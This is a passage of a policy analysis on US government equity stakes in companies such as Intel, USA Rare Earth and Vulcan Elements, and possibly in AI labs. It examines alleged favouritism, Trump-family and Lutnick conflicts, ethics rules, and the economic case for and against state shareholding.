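Equal stakes remove the government's financial reason to favor one company over another only if they are equal percentages. If the government owned 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a regulatory decision moved $10 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, the public would gain $500 million on its OpenAI stake and lose the same amount on its Anthropic stake. If the stakes were instead equal in dollar value, the government would own a smaller percentage of the more valuable company and would gain when value moved from that company to the less valuable one.

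Even if all of today's leading companies contributed stakes, the government would still have a reason to protect them from new competitors. They could also all gain from weaker safety rules, so equal stakes wouldn't remove the pressure in the software example.

An index fund deals with that problem better. If the public exchanged $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares for an index fund with 1% of its money in OpenAI, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would directly cost the public about $43 million instead of $4.3 billion. The fund would also own shares in banks and other companies that an AI-assisted attack might harm, so its value would reflect some of the harm that OpenAI's share price did not. But the public would lose most of the special connection with AI that the partnership is supposed to provide.

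A trustee is most useful for stopping officials from using the shares as leverage, if the law prevents the president from firing the trustee over a disagreement. But a trustee can't stop a regulator from knowing that a delay would cost the public money. Recusal rules would help by separating the staff who manage the shares from those who review models. They work less well at the top of government, because the president is responsible for both and can't hand the whole conflict to someone else.

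Clearer rules for releasing models would address the conflict more directly. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn restrictions. If officials had to record their reasons and apply the same tests to each company, a court could check whether they had favored a partly state-owned company over its rivals.

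Some of the evidence would have to remain secret because, as Hickok acknowledges, publishing the hacking benchmark could show adversaries which methods the government can detect. But she notes that the June order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role in checking the decisions. Auditors with security clearance could compare how officials had treated different companies without publishing the tests. Congress could require such audits before the government accepted any AI company's shares, so that officials wouldn't be writing the rules for a company that the public already partly owned.

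## Favouritism, pressure and private gain

Critics of the government's deals accuse officials of choosing companies for their connections, forcing companies to give up shares, hurting competitors, and enriching themselves or their relatives. Each accusation needs different evidence. For example, a president's son could profit from a company that officials picked on merit, and officials could help a friend's company without earning anything themselves.

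| Accusation | What would establish it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Officials chose a company for its connections | A request from someone close to the company, and easier treatment than similar applicants got | An investor with political ties |
| Officials forced a company to give shares | A threat to withhold money the company was owed, or to use an unrelated power against it | A request for shares in return for new money |
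| A partly state-owned company hurt its rivals | A contract, customer or permit that a rival lost because of the stake | A rise in the company's share price |
| Officials or their relatives profited | A payment or gain that came from the deal | Shares that rose for other reasons |

Even a proven profit isn't necessarily a bribe. Bribery law requires a corrupt link between something of value and an official decision.

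### Vulcan Elements and 1789 Capital

The best evidence of political help concerns Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina start-up that makes rare-earth magnets for products such as drones and satellites. In August 2025 it announced that it had raised $65 million from investors including 1789 Capital, the venture capital firm that Donald Trump Jr. joined as a partner after his father's election. Vulcan was then worth about $200 million. In November the Pentagon announced a conditional loan of $620 million. The Commerce Department promised another $50 million in return for a $50 million stake and the right to buy more later. Estimates of Vulcan's value rose to about $2 billion.

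ProPublica reporter Robert Faturechi found that the loan request came from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and friend of Trump Jr. A Pentagon official told him that, of dozens of possible deals, Vulcan's was the only one initiated by a top presidential aide. Staff finished the review in weeks, when it normally takes many months. The Washington Post separately reported that Vulcan had moved ahead of other firms waiting for loans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026).

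Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said Trump Jr. had not discussed Vulcan with Navarro and didn't know how the deal came together. 1789 Capital said it had no role and learned of the loan only when it became public. The Pentagon said political connections "play absolutely no role" in its funding decisions, and Vulcan also denied that politics was involved (Northey 2025, *‘Never met Donald Trump Jr.’*). Navarro did not answer ProPublica's questions.

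This is good evidence that Vulcan got special treatment, but weaker evidence of why. Navarro could have backed Vulcan for its products, since he often talks about China's control of rare earths, and China produced the world's entire supply of one metal used in missile magnets. Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee say that Vulcan's founder met 1789 Capital in July 2025 and that Trump Jr. came up. That suggests the company knew about the connection, but it doesn't suggest that Trump Jr. used it.

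Trump Jr. shares in 1789 Capital's profits, so he probably gained on paper when Vulcan's value rose. Nobody has published the size of the firm's stake.

The hurry may also have been bad for taxpayers. The Pentagon announced an $80 million loan to Vulcan's partner, ReElement, at the same time. Officials later doubted ReElement's revenue projections and technology, and Bloomberg reported that they might not make the loan.

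### Cantor Fitzgerald and USA Rare Earth

Howard Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald for decades before he became Commerce secretary in February 2025. He then transferred his stake to his children, and his sons now run the firm. In January 2026 his department announced a letter of intent to give USA Rare Earth up to $1.6 billion in grants and loans and to take 10% of the company. The deal required USA Rare Earth to raise private money. The company hired Cantor as the lead firm to find buyers and sold 69.8 million shares for $1.5 billion.

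In a July letter to Cantor's chairman, Brandon Lutnick, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) calculated that Cantor may have earned millions or tens of millions of dollars. USA Rare Earth reported about $50 million in financing costs for the sale, but Cantor's fee was probably lower because a second firm, Moelis, also worked on it.

Lutnick had promised that, for a year after resigning from Cantor, he would stay out of specific matters in which he knew the firm was a party or represented one. The January announcement probably fell within that year, but the final agreement of 3 June 2026 came after it. USA Rare Earth's chief executive, Barbara Humpton, said that Lutnick met her in November 2025, introduced her to officials who controlled the money and asked what it would take to "go faster and scale further". Whether he broke his promise depends on whether he knew at the time that Cantor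 was involved.

Asked to explain the choice of Cantor, Humpton said the company went with "the team who knew us". Cantor had helped USA Rare Earth go public. In 2023, while Lutnick still ran Cantor, it had also worked on the stock market listing of the shell company that USA Rare Earth later merged with. This history is a plausible business reason for hiring Cantor, but it also gave Lutnick a reason to check whether his old firm was involved.

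If the $277 million grant paid for the 16.1 million USA Rare Earth shares in the January deal, the government paid about $17.20 a share, while private investors paid about $21.50. Those prices don't suggest that the department was generous to the company, so the case for a conflict of interest depends on Cantor's fee.

### Ties among quantum, chip and AI companies

Several technology companies also have reported connections with officials or the president's family.

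| Company | Connection | Federal money | Government stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiQuantum, quantum computers | 1789 Capital invested in September 2025 | $100 million from Commerce; $125 million agreement with a Pentagon research agency in July 2026 | Yes |
| Cerebras, AI chips | 1789 Capital is an investor | $45 million Pentagon contract in April 2025 | None reported |
| xAI, AI models | A senior Pentagon official owned shares | Contract worth $2 million to $200 million in July 2025 | None reported |
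| Anduril, AI and weapons | 1789 Capital invested in June 2025 | $2.9 billion of Navy support for a shipyard, announced in October 2026 | None reported |

Of these, only PsiQuantum has a government stake. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office listed it among investments that could enrich Trump Jr. But PsiQuantum had worked with an Air Force laboratory since 2022, and it won another military contract five months before 1789 Capital invested. Commerce also offered up to $100 million each to five other quantum companies on the same day in May 2026. The connection may have helped, but the award can be explained without it.

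Emil Michael, who oversaw the Pentagon's AI work, owned a stake in xAI. It was worth between $500,000 and $1 million when the Pentagon added xAI late to a group of AI contracts, according to *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. He later sold the stake under an order from the federal ethics office, for a profit of $24 million. The contract started at $2 million, so it can't explain much of that gain. The letter doesn't show that Michael chose xAI, but he did own part of a supplier in the area he was responsible for.

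In July the Washington Post counted $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans to 15 companies in which the president's sons had invested. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) put active or promised contracts at more than $6 billion by October. These totals mix large, established contractors with start-ups, and Anduril has had federal contracts since 2019. The totals show how much the family could gain from federal decisions, but not that the family influenced those decisions.

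A Trump Organization spokesperson said that both sons were passive minority investors with no role in government contracts, and the White House said there were "no conflicts of interest". The Inquirer noted that no evidence had surfaced that either son had improperly used political connections for these companies, and that lobbying for them wouldn't be illegal.

### Trading before announcements

Anyone who learns early about a stake could make money from it. On the morning of 21 May 2026, the day Commerce announced the quantum deals, Rigetti's shares were up 16.9%, according to *Quantum Computing Stocks Break Out After Government Stake* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026).

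A purchase before that date doesn't prove inside knowledge, because newspapers had reported the talks months earlier. Sherwood News' *Quantum stocks soar after report that the Trump administration is in talks* names IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave as being in talks with Commerce. Someone who bought all three because of that report would have been right about Rigetti and D-Wave but wrong about IonQ, which was not among the nine companies in May.

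The president's own trades have attracted more attention. On 6 January 2026 his accounts bought $500,000 to $1 million of Nvidia shares and $50,000 to $100,000 of AMD shares. A week later, Commerce cleared both companies to sell certain AI chips to China. NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations’ Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026) also lists a purchase of $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia shares in February.

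The accounts made more than 3,600 trades in three months, or nearly 60 per trading day. With that many trades, some would come just before good news by chance. The Trump Organization says that outside financial institutions make all the decisions, largely through automated systems, and that Trump and his family get no notice of trades. Records of who placed the January orders, and why, would be a good test of this claim.

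The accounts began buying Intel shares in March, about seven months after the government got its stake. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, notes that nobody has alleged insider trading. Trump also bought between $1 million and $5 million of Intel's debt, according to a New York Times report relayed in Raw Story's *‘This is truly insane’*. Even without inside information, he can make decisions about Intel that affect both the public's investment and his own.

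A relative can profit even if the government never takes a stake. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was discussing lending to and investing in drone companies, including Unusual Machines, in which Trump Jr. owns shares worth millions of dollars. The company's share price rose by 50%.

### Did officials force companies to give shares?

Intel remains the best-documented case of pressure. Trump demanded its chief executive's resignation, and a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company about the consequences of refusing. For other chip companies, the public evidence mostly shows officials setting conditions for funding.

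In August 2025 an official told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department would not seek shares from companies that were increasing their American investments. Tom's Hardware's *White House won't ask for ownership stake in TSMC or Micron* summarised the choice as "Spend more or give up some shares." Micron increased its planned spending and later got an extra $275 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Intel was losing money and slowing construction, so it was poorly placed to promise more spending.

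The rule has a sensible purpose, since Congress passed the CHIPS Act to get factories built. But the government was applying it to companies that already had signed awards, which looks more like pressure than applying it to new awards would.

When setting the size of new factory awards, the Commerce Department has since considered whether the company would provide equity, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). It also amended existing awards to 14 companies. The Congressional Research Service found in July that only Intel, Micron and TSMC had publicly announced changes to their spending or awards, so at least 11 companies had amendments without any such announcement. Some of these amendments could be routine changes to deadlines, but outsiders can't tell whether officials pressed for anything else.

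The Democratic representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the proposed terms of the USA Rare Earth deal let the Commerce Department keep an equity stake even if it decided not to invest, according to Reuters' *US House Democrat blasts Commerce’s ‘highly concerning’ $1.6B USA Rare Earth deal* (2026). That term may have given the government leverage over the company once it signed, but a company might accept such a term freely to attract private investors.

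### Customers, investors and competitors

Intel needs outside customers for its foundry business, and the government can influence many of the companies that might become customers or investors. In September 2025, about four weeks after the government's agreement with Intel, Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in the company. Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to export its best chips, so it had a reason to please the department. It also had a business reason to invest, because Intel agreed to make processors designed to work with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no involvement. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that anyone in government arranged the investment.

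GlobalFoundries is a clearer case of official help for a partly state-owned company. The government already held shares in it when the United States and Japan announced the Japanese financing for its new plants. Other chipmakers have to find their own investors or customers to pay for new factories. But none has shown that it lost business because of this deal, and the first plant isn't due to open until 2029, according to Ehsan.

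The government also owns part of Intel, which competes with GlobalFoundries for some foundry customers. Helping one company could reduce the value of the government's stake in the other.

Commerce hasn't consistently favoured Intel over its competitors. AMD is Intel's main rival in processors for personal computers and servers, yet the department cleared some of AMD's AI chips for export to China while it owned Intel shares. AMD has to pay the government's charge on those chips, but officials had asked for a share of the revenue before the Intel agreement. The 2026 chip tariff also isn't good evidence that the government rewarded Intel, because its exemptions apply regardless of who makes the chips.

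A rival might have a better complaint about access to officials. Patriot Critical Minerals, which was seeking a Pentagon loan, hired a lobbyist to arrange an introduction. The Pentagon had considered and rejected the company, and its records don't give the reasons. Patriot's chief executive told Faturechi that he hoped a company didn't "need to be chums with Trump Jr." If Vulcan did go ahead of other applicants, those companies may have lost time or private investors, even if their applications were weaker.

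### How officials choose companies

The Commerce Department's research office at least publishes its selection criteria, but the Pentagon relies more on personal contacts. Under Biden, companies applied to the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which reviewed applications slowly. Trump's officials expanded the office's lending authority from about $1 billion to $200 billion and began looking for companies themselves, often through people they already knew.

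Officials' personal contacts can be a reasonable way to find good suppliers, especially when only a few companies can make what the Pentagon needs. Private investors also use their contacts, but they risk their own or their clients' money rather than the public's. A company that officials reject can't easily check whether they overlooked it for a bad reason.

In 2026 the Pentagon also created the Economic Defense Unit to find and carry out deals. Taylor-Kale puts their value at up to $200 billion and gives the unit's informal name as "Deal Team Six". The unit's head, George Kollitides, used to run the defence business of Cerberus, a private equity firm founded by Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg. Kollitides is a temporary employee who can keep private work. Warren and her colleagues argue that his advisory roles at investment firms create a conflict of interest.

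Outsiders can't easily track public money after a deal. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and do little to track its later value, so the rise in the Intel stake's value appeared in no budget document. Congress required much more disclosure after the 2008 bank rescue, including quarterly reports from a special inspector general.

### Which ethics rules apply?

The main criminal law on conflicts of interest bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it has large gaps when applied to the people in these cases.

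| Person | What the rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| President | Disclosing trades, and obeying bribery and insider trading laws | The criminal conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply |
| Cabinet secretary | Staying out of matters that affect the secretary's own, spouse's or minor children's finances | The criminal law doesn't generally count adult children's finances |
| Temporary government employee | Staying out of official matters that affect a private employer's finances | The employee can keep the private job, and may file financial reports that aren't public |
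| Adult relative outside government | Obeying ordinary laws such as those on fraud and insider trading | No duty to disclose investments or avoid government contractors |

A separate regulation forbids officials from using their positions for the private gain of relatives or friends. It could apply to Navarro if he helped Vulcan in order to benefit Trump Jr., but not merely because his request had that effect. Lutnick's promise about Cantor covered only a year, so later department deals involving his sons' firm would not break it.

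Trump repeatedly missed deadlines for reporting trades, and his own appointees are responsible for enforcing those deadlines, according to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws*. Late reports make it harder to connect a purchase with a decision while the decision is still news.

### What the inquiries have found

By early December 2026, no inspector general or GAO report had found that family ties influenced a government stake, and none had cleared any of the deals. Most of the scrutiny has come from Democrats in Congress, who can ask questions but can't issue subpoenas without a majority. House Republicans blocked an attempt to subpoena Trump Jr. about Vulcan.

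On 4 August, Warren and three other Democrats asked the Pentagon's inspector general to review awards to companies connected with the Trump family. He had declined several of their earlier requests on other subjects, and in October Democrats were still pressing him to investigate. In August, two senior Democrats also asked GAO to examine how agencies manage risks and conflicts of interest in mining stakes, according to S&P Global (2026).

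The Commerce inspector general's office has started evaluating how the department oversees advanced chips. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that Lofgren asked the office to also examine Lutnick's decisions on Nvidia, Cantor's financial interests and any trades in Nvidia by the Trump family. According to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026), Commerce replied to similar questions in November that Lutnick had sold his interests and followed his ethics agreement, and Cantor called the claims inaccurate. The evaluation concerns export controls, so it may include little about the government's stakes.

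### The defence, and what critics would change

The administration's main defence is that China's hold on critical supplies is an urgent problem and the old process was too slow. A White House spokesperson said officials were securing minerals at "Trump Speed". The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Michael Duffey, told Congress that equity pressures companies to grow without the government "pursuing control", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s investment deals draw congressional scrutiny* (2026).

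Urgency is a good reason to hire more reviewers or to approach companies directly, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon can't publish its reasons after a deal, or why an official's former firm should work on a deal.

Taylor-Kale accepts government equity in principle but argues that the current approach risks favouritism, and wants Congress to add protections against political patronage. Proposals for the 2027 defence bill include a code of conduct for the Pentagon's investment staff. The Senate Armed Services Committee also considered barring the Office of Strategic Capital from buying shares in companies partly owned by the president, the vice president, cabinet members, other officials involved in investment decisions, or their families.

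That ban would have missed the main cases. The Office of Strategic Capital offered Vulcan a loan, and Commerce took the shares. Commerce also made the deals with PsiQuantum and USA Rare Earth. The concern about Lutnick's sons is about a fee rather than a stake in the mining company. A rule covering these cases would have to apply to every agency, include loans and grants, and require companies to disclose whom they paid to help with the deal.

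## Whether government shareholding serves the economy

Stricter ethics rules could stop officials' relatives from profiting. But whether the government should buy shares at all depends on what ownership achieves that a grant, loan or purchase contract wouldn't, and on what harm it does to the rest of the economy.

Both parties are split on government shareholding. The Council on Foreign Relations describes support for a more active state from Bernie Sanders on the left to JD Vance on the right. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a national fund to give Americans a stake in the wealth of the big AI companies (Scott, 2026, *Trump's $27.7 Billion Government Equity Stakes Draw Unexpected Interest From Progressive Democrats*). But the Republican senator Rand Paul asked in August 2025 whether owning part of Intel was a step towards socialism. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher,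 who helped run the CHIPS Act programme under Biden, have also warned about the Intel stake.

### The case for owning shares

Private investors have little reason to pay for supplies that the country would need only in a war or an embargo. A rare-earth mine may lose money whenever China sells more cheaply, even though American weapons depend on the metals. Scott Bessent used this argument in October 2025, after China tightened its controls on rare earths. He said that a country facing a non-market economy like China has to "exercise industrial policy" (investingLive, 2025). In remarks published by the U.S. Treasury, he blamed earlier policymakers for valuing cheap inputs without asking whether a country could stay sovereign after losing control of them.

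That is an argument for public support, which could take many forms. Jonathan Hillman, who leads the Council on Foreign Relations' work on tracking the deals, adds a second condition. He said in Patterson and Mallaby's podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that an industry should be short of private money as well as strategically important. He thinks quantum computing meets both conditions, because an adversary with a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects phones and banks, and investors can't tell when such a machine will arrive.

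Sebastian Mallaby, one of the hosts, objected that Alphabet already spends almost $1 billion a year on quantum research. Hillman replied that China is outspending the United States. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because a country can be behind without its investors having failed. Some of the start-ups do seem to be short of private capital, but it is hard to see a shortage at IBM, which was due to get half the money in the May quantum deals and could pay for a wafer subsidiary itself.

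Arnab Datta, who works for the think tanks Employ America and the Institute for Progress, makes the best case for shares in particular. He argues that companies without revenue need "patient capital", since they would struggle to repay a loan. He quotes Daleep Singh, a former economic adviser to Biden, who thinks equity makes most sense for projects that need a lot of money up front, may take more than ten years to pay off, and carry political risks that investors feel unable to assess.

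Shares also let taxpayers profit from the companies that succeed, and those profits are needed to cover the losses on companies that fail. Suppose the government puts $100 million into each of ten start-ups. Seven fail, two keep their value and one becomes worth ten times as much. Loans would return $300 million plus some interest, while shares would be worth $1.2 billion.

Congress used this reasoning in 1980, when it attached warrants to the rescue of the carmaker Chrysler. Chrysler repaid its loans seven years early, and the government made about $300 million from the warrants, according to Employ America. The Energy Department did less well from its support for clean technology. CSIS contrasts the department's loan guarantee for Solyndra, a solar company that failed, with its backing for Tesla. The department had warrants in Tesla, but Tesla's early repayment in 2013 cancelled them. As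 a result, taxpayers bore Solyndra's losses and got only interest from Tesla.

### The case against

Critics doubt that officials can tell which companies deserve the money. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *When Washington Buys Intel, It Owns You Too* argues that government "mostly picks losers", and points out that years of federal support for technology hadn't made Intel a leader. Datta supports equity in principle but shares some of this worry. He and Peter Harrell wrote that the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth company, effectively gave it a monopoly on making magnets. Niron Magnetics, a Minnesota start-up, is working on magnets that need no rare earths. If Niron's technology proved better, the government would own part of the company that Niron threatened.

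A government shareholder may also keep a weak company going because closing it would be embarrassing. Scott Lincicome, a trade economist and lawyer at the Cato Institute, warned in January 2026 of politicised "zombie companies" that absorb workers and capital better companies could use.

Lincicome's main concern is that private investors may start betting on which company the government will choose next instead of which has the best product. In his view, this would harm the economy even if the government's own shares did well. USA Rare Earth's shares rose sharply when the government announced its stake, and Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that speculators were "trying to think like Trump".

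Selling the stakes is also hard. Datta wants the government to set the conditions for a sale before it invests, for instance by selling its shares first when a start-up lists on the stock exchange. But he admits that fixed rules work badly when a company misses a target after making real progress, or needs more money to survive. The announced terms for Intel include no date or condition for selling. Bharat Ramamurti, another former Biden adviser, told Politico that a Democratic president would inevitably inherit the stakes and have to decide what to do with them.

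### How Intel fits these arguments

The security argument applies to Intel better than to almost any other company in the portfolio. Factories in Taiwan make more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Intel is the only US-based company that can make its own advanced chips.

The argument about patient capital hardly applies to Intel. Datta writes that the company could easily raise money from private investors, and that its real problem was the extra cost of building in the United States. Events have supported him. In August 2026 Intel set out to sell $15 billion of new shares, partly to pay for its delayed Ohio factory, and later raised the amount to $20 billion, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The government declined to buy any. A defender of the stake could reply that the government's backing had helped put Intel in a strong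 position to raise the money.

Giving taxpayers a share of the gain is a better reason for the government to own stock, since they were already paying Intel billions. But Datta thinks warrants do this better than stock when a company has access to investors.

Schmidt and Fisher point out that the government wanted to support Intel's foundry but bought shares in the whole company. Most of Intel's value comes from the division that designs and sells its own chips. Datta gives that division an operating margin of 26%, against minus 58% for the foundry. If Intel underfunded the foundry to invest in its profitable products, the government's shares might rise while the policy failed.

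### What the share price can't tell us

On 2 July 2026 Trump told CNBC that he thought the country had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months" from Intel. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) calculates that the paper gain was about $15.5 billion by 6 November. Either figure would be a very good return, but neither is evidence that the policy worked unless Intel is compared with something else.

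| Comparison | What it would reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intel with the same grants and no government shareholder | Whether ownership itself helped | None directly; the deal paid Intel sooner and with fewer conditions, but promised almost no new money |
| The wider chip market | Whether Intel did better than its industry | Well ahead in the summer of 2026; much of the gain has since gone |
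| The factories and customers that the policy sought | Whether the policy met its goal | Smaller foundry losses, a delayed factory in Ohio and unfinished work for outside customers |

The most important comparison is with what would have happened under plain grants, which nobody can observe. Even the effect of the grants already made is uncertain. Reason argues that early CHIPS Act money mostly went to factories that companies would have built anyway, or to plants of doubtful value. If so, the grants achieved little, and converting them into shares at least got taxpayers something back. That would be a reason to favor the stake as an investment but doubt its value as industrial policy.

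Other investors who bought Intel at around the same time also did well. Nvidia paid $23.28 a share for a $5 billion stake, which was worth about $12 billion on 6 November. The government gained more in percentage terms because it paid less per share, a price it negotiated with a company it was supposed to be supporting.

Mallaby noted in the summer that Intel's shares had risen far more than the main index of American-listed chip companies. Intel then fell 60% from its June record. Arm and Marvell, two other chip companies, fell 60% and 55% from their own June records, according to Phillips. Two companies are too few to represent the chip market, but such similar falls look more like a result of fading hopes about AI than a response to anything Washington did. Optimism about AI probably also caused some of Intel's earlier rise.

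Intel's business results are mixed. Its sales to data centres rose 78% in the third quarter, to $7.3 billion, which helps explain investors' excitement. Foundry revenue rose 58% to $6.7 billion, but Xinhua notes that this includes chips made for Intel's other divisions, so it doesn't measure demand from outside customers. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that the foundry still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter. Four such quarters would add up to $7.6 billion, an improvement on losses of more than $13 billion in 2024 and more than $10 billion in 2025. But the foundry's work for outside customers was still unfinished.

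Mallaby also criticized the deal over job losses, saying that Intel had cut about 15% of its staff since the government invested. Intel had announced cuts of that size in July 2025, a month before the deal, so the stake can't have caused them, though it didn't prevent them either.

### Lincicome's critique and Thompson's reply

A year after the Intel deal, Lincicome (2026) made the most complete case against it in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*. He wrote that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had grown only as fast as the chip industry over that year. He attributed some of the difference to Lip-Bu Tan's turnaround, but "a good chunk" to political favour.

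The $268 billion shows how far Intel had moved away from its industry, but it is much less useful as a measure of misallocated capital. When one investor buys Intel shares from another, the seller has the same amount of cash to put into something else. Intel receives money only when it issues new shares, as it did for SoftBank and Nvidia and planned to do in August. A politically inflated price would have made it cheaper for Intel to raise money in that August sale. The distortion there could be serious, but it would involve roughly $20 billion rather than $268 billion.

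In his January article, Lincicome also seems to infer too much from a fall in Intel's share price. The company's market value had risen by more than $180 billion since before the government invested, then fell by almost $60 billion after disappointing results. He took the fall as a strong sign that politics had driven "the bulk" of the rise. But it erased only about a third of the rise, and share prices also fall after bad results at companies with no government owner.

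Lincicome is more convincing about the rest of the portfolio. Without Intel, he writes, the government's picks had returned little by August, and several traded below what the government had paid. The argument for sharing gains depends on successes covering failures, so it matters if there has been only one success, and the government funded that one with grants it had already promised to a large company. It is still early, however, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, important tests come in 2028, when xLight is due to test its prototype, USA Rare Earth to open new facilities and MP Materials to expand its magnet production.

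He also calls the gains an illusion, arguing that the government is unlikely to sell because private investors would then sell too. This looks too pessimistic. Intel's shares fell only 4% when the company announced its August share sale, one of the largest ever by an already listed company. A government exit might frighten investors more, but the government could announce a slow schedule in advance so that no single sale looked like a loss of confidence.

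Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, wrote the best reply a year earlier, in answer to Lincicome's first attack on the deal. In Stratechery's *U.S. Intel*, he accepts every cost that Lincicome lists and still calls the stake the "least bad option". His argument runs as follows:

- If China attacked Taiwan, the United States could lose access to most advanced chips, so it needs at least one manufacturer of its own.
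- No start-up could replace Intel, because learning to make the best chips takes decades and hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Intel can't afford its next generation of technology without a large outside customer, and no customer wants to design chips for a factory that Intel might abandon.
- A government that owns part of Intel implicitly promises that the factories will stay open, which Intel can't credibly promise alone.

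Lincicome's January article responds to the security argument by proposing lower taxes, faster permits, more skilled immigration and long-term purchase contracts. Most of these wouldn't reassure a nervous customer, but a long-term contract might, especially if Intel had to pay a large penalty for closing the factory. The government could sign such a contract without owning any shares.

The promise is the weak point in Thompson's case, because the Intel agreement lets the company abandon its next generation of chips without penalty and commits the government to vote with the board that would make that decision. Customers would have to rely on a president's willingness to intervene. The prospect of intervention could still have some value, but by late October it had not brought a clear commitment from a major customer.

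Officials may have tried to find Intel a customer. Trump and Howard Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to have chips made by Intel when he came to the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, which Apple got. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between the two companies, which was still unconfirmed when Lincicome wrote. Cook was at the White House on 6 August, more than two weeks before the government announced its stake in Intel. If the pressure dates from that visit, the stake can't have caused it, though owning shares would have given officials another reason to keep pressing.

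Thompson sees a benefit in such pressure, because a foundry improves by making chips for demanding customers. But a customer that accepts worse chips to please the president is subsidising Intel without a vote in Congress. If the country needs someone to buy from Intel while it improves, the government could openly pay customers to do so, which would let voters see the cost. Thompson's argument therefore supports helping Intel's foundry more strongly than it supports the government owning a stake in the company.

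### General Motors and AIG

After the 2008 crisis, the government owned most of General Motors and almost all of AIG. It sold its last AIG shares in 2012 and its last General Motors shares in 2013.

| | Public money | Final result | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $49.5 billion | Loss of roughly $10 billion | Mainly shares |
| AIG | Up to $182 billion committed | Gain of $22.7 billion | Shares, plus interest and fees on loans |

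The government rescued AIG and General Motors because it feared what their collapse would do to banks, suppliers and workers, so profit is a poor test of whether the rescues succeeded. It made money on AIG and lost $10 billion on General Motors, but that loss could be a reasonable price for avoiding a collapse. CSIS wrongly lists the car industry rescue as an example of a financial return to taxpayers.

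AIG is useful evidence on what happens when the government sells its stake. The Treasury sold its shares in six public offerings between May 2011 and December 2012, and private investors didn't abandon the company. But the government had made it clear from the beginning that it wanted to leave, and both companies had a reason to want it gone. The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026), a conservative critique of the new stakes, similarly distinguishes past ownership, which was mostly temporary and for emergencies, from the present deals.

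Neither rescue helps much in judging whether a small stake can build up an industry. Both companies needed cash within weeks, and the government could measure success by whether they survived. Survival is a poor measure for a quantum start-up, which may last for years on public money without ever building a useful computer.

### Research on state-owned companies

Economists have mostly studied companies that a government controls. Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States in 1983. After allowing for differences such as size and industry, they found that state-owned companies were less profitable and less efficient than private ones. Companies with mixed ownership did no better than fully state-owned ones. A large 2001 review by William Megginson and Jeffry Netter also broadly concluded that state-owned companies perform worse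 than private ones.

The unfavorable finding about mixed ownership comes from companies in which governments had real influence over management. A shareholder that holds 10% of the votes and has promised to support the board has much less influence. The comparison is closer where officials direct the company, as they did when US Steel reversed its plans for Granite City.

Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song used data on individual industrial companies to study China's reforms between 1998 and 2007, when the state closed or sold many small firms and merged large ones into groups that it still controlled. The surviving state companies caught up with private ones in output per worker but still produced much less per unit of capital, as one would expect if they received cheap financing for political reasons. Hsieh and Song nevertheless credit the reforms with about a fifth of the growth in overall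 industrial productivity, partly because the state stopped supporting its worst companies.

Lincicome cites newer research by International Monetary Fund economists, who estimated that China's industrial policy lowered productivity by 1.2% and GDP by roughly 2%. These are large losses, but the estimate covers subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land. It doesn't isolate the effect of state shareholding, and it applies to American grants at least as much as to American stakes.

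Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, has held stakes in many of the country's leading businesses since 1974. James Ang and David Ding compared the listed companies in its portfolio with other Singaporean companies during the 1990s. Investors valued Temasek's companies more highly, even after allowing for profits, debt, size and industry. This may be because the companies were well managed, or because investors expected the state to look after them, which is how Lincicome explains Intel's share price. The Singapore figures can't fully separate the two explanations.

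Supporters of an active state cite Singapore as proof that it can work. *Reclaiming the Truth from Free-Market Fairy Tales* (2025) notes that the country combines very high state ownership with economic success. A free-market economist writing for Econlib (2018) argues more narrowly, from the example of majority state-owned Singapore Airlines, that ownership does little harm if the government neither subsidises the company nor protects it from competition. However, governments that own companies tend to do both.

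By that standard, the American deals start badly. The government got most of its shares through subsidies, and the Pentagon also guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price. Temasek is also a separate company with professional managers, a commercial mandate and published accounts, while in the United States the officials who hand out grants and write export rules hold the shares themselves.

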